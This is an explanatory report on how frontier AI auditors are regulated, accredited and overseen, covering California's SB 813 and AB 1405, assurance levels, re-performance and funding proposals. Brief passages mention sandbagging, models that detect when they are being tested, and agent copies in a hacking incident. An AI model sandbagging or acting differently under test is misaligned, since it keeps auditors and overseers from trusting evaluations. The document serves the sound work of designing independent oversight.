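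The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. A designated IVO reports each year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to list the IVO's audits or their results, which limits how much outsiders could learn from it about quality.

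### Earlier audits and lawsuits

SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplication where practicable by accepting audits that a company has already had under substantially similar requirements. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on companies' controls, as examples of earlier work that might count, but says a company would have to check for gaps. The gap could be large, since an ISO/IEC 42001 audit needn't examine the quality of a developer's model tests.

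The summary describes IVO designation as a tier built on top of registration. That will probably be true of IVOs that carry out covered audits after 2028, since everyone who does so must register. But SB 813 doesn't require applicants to register first, and it states that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law in order to register. However, it also defines an IVO as an auditor that conducts covered audits, which suggests the summary is right. An evaluation lab that only wants to test models for dangerous abilities will need the agency to clarify whether it must register first.

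The main benefit to a developer is in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit carried out under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a user sues after being injured by a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, the developer could cite an audit of its safety controls as evidence that it had been careful. If the audit found weaknesses that the developer never fixed, the user's lawyer could ask why it hadn't fixed them.

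Earlier drafts offered developers much more protection from lawsuits. In one, certification by an approved private body was a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later draft presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, though the injured person could try to rebut this. The final wording gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but also less reason to shop for a lenient auditor. A certificate that blocked lawsuits would have been very valuable to them, as top credit ratings were to banks before 2008.

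### How METR and an accounting firm would sell the same audit

Suppose that in 2029 a frontier developer wants an outside opinion on whether it followed its published safety framework. It asks METR and a large accounting firm to bid.

METR would first register. It has no standard credential to list, and it might struggle to cite recognised standards for auditing a frontier developer. The law requires auditors to follow such standards only where suitable ones exist, so this shouldn't disqualify METR. It could explain the basis for its methods more easily than most, because it already publishes its error ranges and the weaknesses of its tasks.

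METR would then check its staff. A researcher who had worked on the developer's safety tests eight months earlier couldn't join the audit team, though one who had worked on its accounting software could. METR would also have to consider the free computing it gets from the developer. It could fairly easily defend credits it used only for the audit as part of its access. If it also relied on the developer's credits for its other research, a critic could reasonably call that a financial interest.

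AB 1405's ten-year rule on records might be harder to satisfy. It requires the auditor to keep whatever is needed to show the basis of its results, but an auditor who works on the developer's devices, as METR's researcher did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, has to leave the evidence behind. METR would have to negotiate the right to take copies and store them securely enough that the developer would agree.

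The accounting firm would file the same information and keep its records for just as long. It would already have software for storing working papers, lawyers who know the independence rules, and insurance. It would mainly need to find people who could judge the developer's tests. It would have to ask its consultants whether they had helped the developer write the framework or design its controls, because its professional rules also restrict audits of the firm's own work.

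| | METR | Accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Full filing and annual fee | The same |
| Independence | AB 1405's own rules | Accountants' professional rules |
| Expertise | The team must have the skills the audit needs | General duty of professional competence |
| Report | The contents listed in AB 1405 | Accountants' usual form, if it covers the required subjects |
| Records | Ten years | The same |
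| Complaints | Government Operations Agency | California Board of Accountancy, once the agency finds a violation |

Neither would need IVO status for this job. If the developer wanted an assessor with that status, METR would probably have the stronger application, while the accounting firm might have to hire a testing team or partner with an evaluation lab. A partnership might well produce the best audit, since the promises in the framework concern both what the developer did and how good its tests were. Each partner that did part of a covered audit would probably have to register.

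### Few audits that anyone has to buy

SB 813 states that developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to operate in California, and AB 1405 regulates only the auditors. Demand for audits therefore has to come from customers, investors, worries about lawsuits, or other laws.

One such law is SB 1119, which Newsom signed the day after the two auditor laws. It requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's review of the legislative session on Mondaq. Some of the first legally required audits by California's registered auditors may therefore check whether chatbots are safe for children. That work depends more on knowledge of child psychology than on the ability to measure a model's hacking skills.

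People disagree about whether the law should go further. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models for show, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when only the law makes them undergo an assessment, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. New York's hiring law partly supports both views, since its enforcement was weak and it required only a minimal audit. But a minimal audit that the public can read still seems better than none, and the best way to prevent minimal audits is to require more thorough ones.

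### When the rules take effect

Newsom brought two of the deadlines forward nine days after signing the laws. Under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the agency must publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813 would have required it. The registry of auditors must open by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. The summary on Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, but the section numbers cited in the order show that the May date applies only to the IVO criteria.

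The order didn't change the date when unregistered audits become illegal. If the registry opens on time, auditors will have 13 months when registration is optional. Registrations from that period could give the state an early idea of how many auditors are interested, though some will presumably wait until the last moment.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could amend the order that set these dates. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if the agency missed a date, only the later deadlines in the two laws would bind it.

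### What the governor's experts recommended

The same order called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether California should go beyond voluntary audits. The agency had to consider requiring large frontier developers to accept IVOs on their premises and to have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified. It consulted the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

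The recommendations appeared in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates to 16 November. The governor's office announced it two days later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use.

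This would be a much larger change for auditors than either of the laws. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that wasn't independent or expert enough. IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. By contrast, the agreements that OpenAI signed in November don't promise any regulator the evidence that OpenAI removes from public reports.

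The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose who examines them. Rif Saurous of METR told lawmakers in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Gujarat's experiment supports the idea, though the shortage of evaluation labs would limit how well it worked in California.

Continuous testing would also need many evaluators. If a team of six, the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, stayed at each of five developers all year, and evaluators could spend 60% of their time on such work, California would need about 50 evaluators, twice METR's technical staff.

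Among its smaller proposals, the report recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service. If the surcharge were a percentage, it would raise nothing from METR's risk assessments, because METR doesn't charge developers for them. It would make paid audits more expensive, with the largest surcharge falling on the most thorough ones.

None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and lawmakers can't introduce bills before they return on 7 December. Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. He doesn't mention licensing auditors in the statement CalMatters quotes.

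### The objection about fragmented standards

TechCA and other industry associations opposed the 2025 version of AB 1405, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The software industry objects that state audit rules fragment standards. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a recognised framework for AI audits, after Connecticut and Virginia. A company that sells the same hiring tool in all three might need different evidence for each, and its auditor might have to apply three times. If all 50 states had their own frameworks, the paperwork could take more time than the testing. Large accounting firms have compliance departments to handle it, but a small evaluation lab would have to take people away from its assessments.

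California lawmakers offer a partial answer to the problem of audit rules differing between jurisdictions. SB 813 requires the agency to consider existing standards, align its criteria with them where practicable, and let companies reuse similar audits. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote it, has called on governments and developers to set up standards committees together. Bauer-Kahan argues that rules in one place make it easier to adopt rules in another. California has coordinated with others before, matching the timing of its rules on watermarks for AI-generated content to the EU's in August 2026.

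Lawmakers also removed the part of SB 813 most likely to conflict with other standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety. Removing this part gave people less to disagree about, but it left California with rules for frontier auditors and few agreed criteria for them to audit against. The November report would bring back state standards and renew the objection to them.

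This answer works better for technical standards than for paperwork. Three states could accept the same test of a hiring tool and still each charge an auditor a registration fee. A national rule would be simpler, and Newsom has called for one. But waiting for it could leave companies to assess their own systems, and Bauer-Kahan says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

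The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September 2026. The bill would reduce fragmentation among auditors only if the states accepted the testers the federal government approved.

### Europe, Britain and the White House

The EU's AI Act assigns different examiners to different kinds of AI. Some high-risk systems need approval from a "notified body", a certifier that a national authority has designated. Notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess, can't sell them consultancy, and need staff who understand AI, data and the legal requirements. Certification bodies are used to this kind of work. However, makers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, can assess their own compliance. Outside assessment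 applies mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already require it, such as medical devices.

General-purpose models don't go through notified bodies. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can choose to sign, instead calls for those with the most capable models to bring in qualified independent evaluators. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models, a description that fits METR or Apollo much better than an accounting firm. However, a developer can go without them if it searches and finds no one suitable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it means that a shortage weakens the rule as well as slowing its application.

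Britain has so far relied on the voluntary measures in its 2025 roadmap, though certification or registration of auditors may follow. This approach helps conventional auditors most, because they already have associations that can run exams and registers. It also avoids writing the wrong requirements into law while methods are changing, but for now customers have no official way to rule out an incompetent auditor.

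The federal government asks for even less. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's November agreements suggest that the accord has already brought evaluation labs some work. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that called a friendly consultancy its external auditor, instead of hiring an evaluation lab, wouldn't face a legal penalty under the accord.

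## Proposals to accredit frontier auditors and oversee them

A developer can call a friendly consultancy its external auditor partly because nobody is responsible for deciding who is qualified to audit developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits by how much confidence they support, accrediting the people and organisations that carry them out, and setting up a body to inspect their work. Under a competing proposal, the government would license private verifiers and let developers choose among them.

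### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit reached, because a finding of no problems could come from two people querying a model for three weeks or from a large team going through the developer's records for a year. At the lowest level, the auditor takes much of what the developer says on trust, while at the highest she allows for the possibility that the developer is trying to deceive her.

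| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Who does the audit | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | More of how key systems work, samples of training logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Accredited organisations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
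| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any system or decision the auditor asks about | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body that can inspect the audit | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, computing hardware and short-notice visits | Accredited auditors and subcontractors, probably with a government | Several million dollars a year |

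Suppose a developer says it tests every new model for hacking ability and won't release one that fails. An auditor at AAL-1 would run her own hacking tests, read the documents she was given and ask key staff how the release process works. She might find that the model readily writes working attack code, or that a document contradicts the promise. She couldn't tell whether staff follow the process. In some other industries this wouldn't be called an audit, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

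At AAL-2, an auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's own tests, read the records of release decisions and confirm that the model she tested is the one customers use. She would also look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. These checks should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but not a model that the developer never mentioned.

An AAL-3 auditor would follow training runs and releases as they happened, and use records of the developer's computing to look for undisclosed models. A developer might still deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring. AAL-4 adds physical checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues modelled it partly on arms control, and think the US and China might one day need it to check that both were keeping an AI safety agreement.

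Auditors also have to be more independent at each level. AAL-1 requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and bars auditors from depending on a single client for their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027, if large investments began soon. OpenAI's November agreements suggest the first date was a little optimistic. Apollo's project is long enough for AAL-2 and has much of the required technical access, but it covers only one kind of risk, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can interview. The project fits the price estimate better. Six people working for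 four months do two person-years of work, which would cost $1 million at the $500,000 a year per evaluator assumed earlier.

The levels are still only roughly defined, so two careful readers could disagree about where Apollo's project belongs. Unless the definitions are tightened, developers will probably choose the more flattering label.

### Credentials for people, accreditation for organisations

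Brundage and colleagues want the evaluation organisations to set up a shared accreditation programme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as capability evaluation, alignment, control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned), cybersecurity or biosecurity. A customer could see, for example, that an auditor was qualified to judge tests of a model's hacking ability but not tests of whether it helps people make pathogens.

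This would address the main weakness of current auditor credentials, none of which requires anyone to design, run or criticise a model test. Much would depend on the exam, which the proposal doesn't specify. An endorsement in capability evaluation would add little if candidates earned it by answering 80 multiple-choice questions. In a better exam, each candidate might receive a badly designed test and a few hundred transcripts, then write a conclusion. But experienced evaluators, whose time is scarcest, would have to mark it.

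Organisations would earn accreditation by employing credentialed staff and having a system to control the quality of their work. Shea Brown of BABL AI would build this before anything else. He says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can read impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't find out whether the people behind them have "ever really done any of this". Brown's firm sells audits and a credential, so he could benefit from a formal system. But he's probably right about the clients, because the UK government also found it hard to judge the certificates on offer.

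People without credentials could still work on audits in limited roles, such as technical analysis. A doctoral student who had invented a good test for deception could run it and interpret the results, while an accredited lead auditor took responsibility for the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for people who recently left a developer, who could advise on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit. Lead auditors couldn't directly own shares in the developer, whereas other team members would only have to disclose theirs.

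Universities are the most obvious place to find more auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that evaluation labs and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI, including more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. Many professors, postdocs and graduate students already have much of the technical skill, and could train in auditing and be paid for some work. If 200 of them worked one day a week, they would add the equivalent of 40 full-time evaluators. They would be more useful for designing tests and checking transcripts than for embedded assessments, which need people on site for weeks. Some of the students will hope to work for a developer after they graduate, so the programme would need rules on conflicts of interest.

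### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation is weak evidence that an auditor did a particular job well. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its final standards and give it power to discipline auditors, but as a private body it could pay more than government salaries. It would need to, because its inspectors would have to understand the tests as well as the people who ran them do.

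An inspection would start with the auditor's file, which under the proposal should record her procedures, evidence and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. An inspector might find that the auditor concluded a model couldn't hack a bank's network after trying only one set of tools, or that she left a worrying result out of the final report without explaining why.

A reviewer can't tell from the auditor's file what the auditor failed to notice. To catch such omissions, Brundage and colleagues suggest re-performance, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats the audit. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first auditor tested, and both teams would have to score cheating the same way. It would help if auditors registered their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, as Brundage and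 colleagues recommend.

Re-performance needs extra evaluators, who are already scarce. The programme of 20 large assessments a year described earlier would need 67 evaluators, and repeating half of the assessments in full would raise that to about 100. If inspectors repeated only the tests that mattered most to each conclusion, and this took a tenth of the original work, they could check all 20 assessments with about seven people beyond the original 67. Britain's AI Security Institute could perhaps do some of this, which would avoid asking evaluation labs to check their closest competitors' work.

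An auditor who failed badly could be fined or lose accreditation. Because AAL-2 and higher levels call for accredited auditors, an organisation that lost its accreditation could no longer lead those audits. But the loss only hurts an auditor if customers insist on audits at those levels. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits by accredited auditors when they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, which would give accreditation some commercial value.

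Fines also need to be large enough to matter. Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid just $745,000. Regulators may hesitate to shut out an evaluation lab when there are only a handful, but specialty endorsements would give regulators a milder penalty to use. For instance, regulators could stop a lab from leading biosecurity audits but let it continue to test models for deception.

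The same body could settle disputes between auditors and developers. Under the proposal, a developer could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections would go on the record. An arbitrator would decide disputes about redactions. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would be expected to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Currently, any dispute between Transluce and OpenAI goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

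Passing the necessary laws could take years, especially since Brundage and colleagues want several governments to appoint and remove the body's board members so that no single country controls it. They propose that, in the meantime, developers, donors, investors and insurers pay independent watchdogs to publish reports at least quarterly. These would track how many audits the field can carry out, whether audit reports give enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. The last measure would be especially useful because nobody yet knows how often two frontier auditors agree.

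### What AVERI does

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is the organisation most closely associated with this plan. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, co-founded it in 2025. His *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that tries to make frontier auditing "effective and universal". AVERI had seven staff when it launched in January 2026, and by September it had a director of standards, Patricia Paskov, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

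AVERI writes proposals, lobbies for policies that would increase demand for audits, and builds tools for auditors. One of these, BenchRisk, grades the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it on a developer's private tests and report how good they were without revealing their contents. That could help a lead auditor who suspects a test is weak but can't say why.

AVERI doesn't aim to become a regular auditor, though it has planned some pilot audits to show how such audits could work. It expects to do some of what a PCAOB for AI would do, but through what Brundage calls "soft pressure". It has no power to inspect an auditor's files or stop anyone from selling audits.

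Its funders include foundations, individual donors, an AI insurance company, and several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives. No donor provides most of the money. Five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered it free use of their models. METR would not accept the employees' donations, and an organization with the power to discipline auditors should probably refuse them too. Disclosure seems enough for a think tank, because anyone can check its arguments.

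### AEF-1 and the open letter

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025: METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and a Princeton research group. Its first standard, AEF-1, deals mainly with the terms on which evaluators work. As Brundage and colleagues describe it:

- An evaluator's payment can't depend on the results.
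- Evaluators disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- They choose their own methods, measures and criteria for success, so the developer can't limit them to confirming its preferred test.
- Reports identify the evaluator and the scope, and explain any limits on access or publication.

These terms would make reports easier to interpret, but an evaluation lab could meet all of them and still run a poor test. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would settle questions such as when auditors should see information about training and whether they should use company laptops. The founders also wrote the standard they'll follow. Many professions began this way, and evaluators know where developers have obstructed them. But they have less reason to write demanding rules about their own competence.

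The open letter of September 2026 puts more pressure on developers. According to Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed it, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They asked the most advanced developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who meaningfully disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety employees.

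OpenAI's November agreements bring in several groups, as the letter suggests, but fall short on access and editorial control. Full editorial control for outsiders probably needs some exceptions, since no developer will let them publish an unfixed security flaw. Letting an arbitrator read the redacted passages would be a reasonable way to keep those exceptions narrow.

### When an accounting firm and an evaluation lab share an audit

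Few organisations can examine a developer's models, security and management equally well. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, thinks the expertise is split between auditors and AI researchers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms team up with evaluation labs, either by hiring them as subcontractors or by forming a consortium.

In such a team, the accounting firm might check who approved a release while the evaluation lab tested the model. One lead auditor would decide the scope, combine the findings and take responsibility for the whole report.

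The partners are most likely to miss problems where one's work ends and the other's begins. For example, the lab might test a model in March and find it safe, and the accountants might confirm that a manager approved the April release. If engineers retrained the model in between, both partners could do their jobs correctly and nobody would have tested the version customers got. The lead auditor would have to assign someone to confirm that the tested and released versions matched. Information security creates a similar risk, because a conventional security firm may check for stolen passwords but not for tampering with a model's training data.

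A lead auditor could also put a trusted name on work she doesn't understand. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because there is evidence that signatures improve financial audits. Having to sign gives her a reason to ask questions, but she still needs to know enough to follow the answers. Before signing, she should at least be able to explain how the lab tested the model and what would have changed its conclusion.

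Responsibility can also become unclear when the developer hires the accounting firm and the accounting firm hires the evaluation lab, because the lab's next contract then depends on two companies that may both prefer that it report no problems. The lab should be free to publish a disagreement with the lead auditor, or at least to have it recorded in the report.

### Who would pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the developer, but don't choose between them. Insurers could pay, as could businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. A regulator could run a fund, or an industry body could collect a levy. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on this by the end of 2026, before people in the market became used to developers paying.

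Tech Policy Press published a plan for an AI Assessment Fund, to which all frontier developers would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would start the fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding.

Developers could afford to fund a pool for audits. Twenty AAL-2 audits a year would cost about $20 million, or $4 million for each of five developers. Each share would equal about 2% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in AI safety. A pool would also keep a developer from punishing an evaluation lab by cancelling its fee.

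However, pooling the money doesn't settle who chooses the auditor. If each developer could still pick its own, a lenient evaluator would win as much work as before, even though the fund paid it. If the Frontier Model Forum picked them, evaluators would depend on the whole industry's approval instead of one company's. In Gujarat, the central pool came with random assignment of auditors, and the researchers thought each measure depended on the other. The fund would need a board that developers didn't control, and probably a rule for assigning auditors.

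Insurers have a better incentive, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But some insurers are trying to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and they have no reason to pay for audits of risks they don't cover. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help most with ordinary failures in the use of AI, such as a system that gives a customer's employees faulty code. The dangers that evaluation labs were set up to study are much harder to insure, so the money to audit for them would have to come from governments, donors or a levy.

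### Letting licensed verifiers compete

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in 2023. As Scholl summarises it, the government would set standards for the results it wanted and license private organisations to verify them. Developers that chose to take part would have to satisfy one of these verifiers, and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. Fathom, led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar scheme. One difference is that Hadfield and Clark's verifiers could penalise a developer, whereas Scholl says that Fathom's could only refuse to certify it, and would lose a customer by doing so.

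For example, the government might require that a model not significantly help an untrained person make a pathogen, without specifying how to test this. One verifier might hire biologists to question the model, and another might develop an automated test that takes a day. The verifier with the cheaper and more reliable test would win business, and others would try to improve on it. A government office that wrote the tests itself would have less reason to keep improving them.

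Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the current system is much worse. The public found out about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies chose to disclose them, and no independent institution would have discovered them. They have a point, because a victim that notices an attack may still not know whose agents were responsible. But this supports almost any kind of outside verification, including the inspected profession that Brundage and colleagues want, and doesn't show that verifiers should compete for developers' business.

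Scholl thinks competition would push standards down. Developers want quick, cheap approval, so verifiers have good reason to check only the legal minimum. In some markets, buyers correct this. People who buy a building, for example, want strict fire codes because a fire could harm them. Buyers of AI may feel differently, since much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Some might even prefer a lenient verifier, because the developer could then spend more time on features they wanted.

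Supporters can reply that a licensed verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved caused harm. This would work reasonably well for frequent harms. If chatbots approved by one verifier gave dangerous medical advice ten times as often as chatbots approved by others, a regulator would soon notice. It would work less well for rare disasters. Suppose that strict verification left a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and lenient verification left a 1% chance. After ten years, the strict verifier would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 90% chance, so a regulator who looked only at results would usually see no difference between them.

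To catch a lenient verifier, the regulator would have to inspect its work and perhaps redo it. Fathom seems to have moved in this direction in July 2026, when it called for independence rules, accreditation and clearer liability for evaluators. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that paid evaluators will always seem less than impartial, so accreditors have to oversee them. With those additions, the market version looks much like Brundage and colleagues' plan. The two camps also overlap, since Fathom helps fund AVERI and Hadfield advises it.

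If verifiers were liable for harm that a competent check would have prevented, they would have less reason to grant a one-day approval. But an evaluation lab couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and fear of lawsuits might keep the best labs away from the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who acted in good faith and followed established practice, but would keep either the auditor or the developer liable for any harm within the scope of the audit. They are warier of protecting developers, because giving them broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off.

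Scholl also doubts Freedman's claim that private verifiers could "insulate the facts" from politics. He notes that the safety of vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. That is true, but the point applies to every proposal here. A government that disliked an auditor's findings could pressure an inspector as easily as a licensing office, which is a good reason to let several countries appoint the board.

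### Standards that go out of date

Any accreditor has to write down what a competent audit involves, and AI may change faster than the written requirements. ISO took 19 months after publishing ISO/IEC 42001 to publish the rules for certifying companies against it. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier only while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model could therefore enter and leave the frontier before a committee working at ISO's pace finished writing its rules.

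The Hugging Face attack illustrates the risk. A standard written in January 2026 might sensibly have required auditors to test whether a model could hack a network, without requiring them to test what 1,200 copies would do if they could message one another. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing groups of agents.

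Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change. A standard could require auditors to test systems the way the developer uses them, which would have covered the agents in July without mentioning them. Governments could help keep the methods current. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, is trying to build common approaches to evaluation. Accreditors could refer to guidance such as its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) and adopt each new version without rewriting their own rules.

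A careless auditor can claim to have met a general goal. If a detailed rule requires 50 tests, anyone can count them, but under a general goal somebody has to judge whether the tests were good enough. General goals therefore rely more on skilled inspectors, and without such inspectors a detailed rule may be better, even if part of it is out of date.

Audit conclusions and credentials go out of date as well. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model or its safety filters. They would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they occurred, and monitor the fastest changes by computer. Credentials should get similar checks, because an evaluator who passed an exam on capability testing in 2026 may never have dealt with a model that can detect when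 it is being tested. The thirty hours of courses that ISACA requires over three years wouldn't prove she had kept up, so endorsements should probably require a new practical test every year or two.

### Licensing before there are enough auditors

Strict entry rules, such as limits on income from a single client, could exclude some of the few people who know how to do this work. Other professions often see a risk to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An evaluation lab whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, which exceeds either limit. It would need at least seven such clients to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many. A large accounting firm would pass easily because it has thousands of other customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier auditing might need a higher limit.

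Experience requirements could cause the same problem. If lead auditors needed three previous frontier audits, hardly anyone would qualify, and those who did could decide who else got the chance to qualify. ISO faced this problem with ISO/IEC 42001 and let auditors substitute other experience for about two years. Frontier accreditors could also count other experience, such as published evaluations or work on an assessment that someone else led.

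Brundage and colleagues' plan is less vulnerable to this objection than a general licence would be, because it allows unaccredited specialists to contribute and doesn't require accreditation for AAL-1 audits. A new evaluation lab could start with those audits and build a record. The EU's code of practice may also help newcomers, because it expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

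Delaying accreditation has drawbacks too. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" in a field this undeveloped. Customers who can't judge quality will tend to hire evaluators they have heard of, which also shuts out newcomers, without anyone checking whether the known evaluators deserve their reputation. A sensible first step would be to accredit lead auditors and inspect their work, while letting anyone do the testing if a lead auditor will take responsibility for them.
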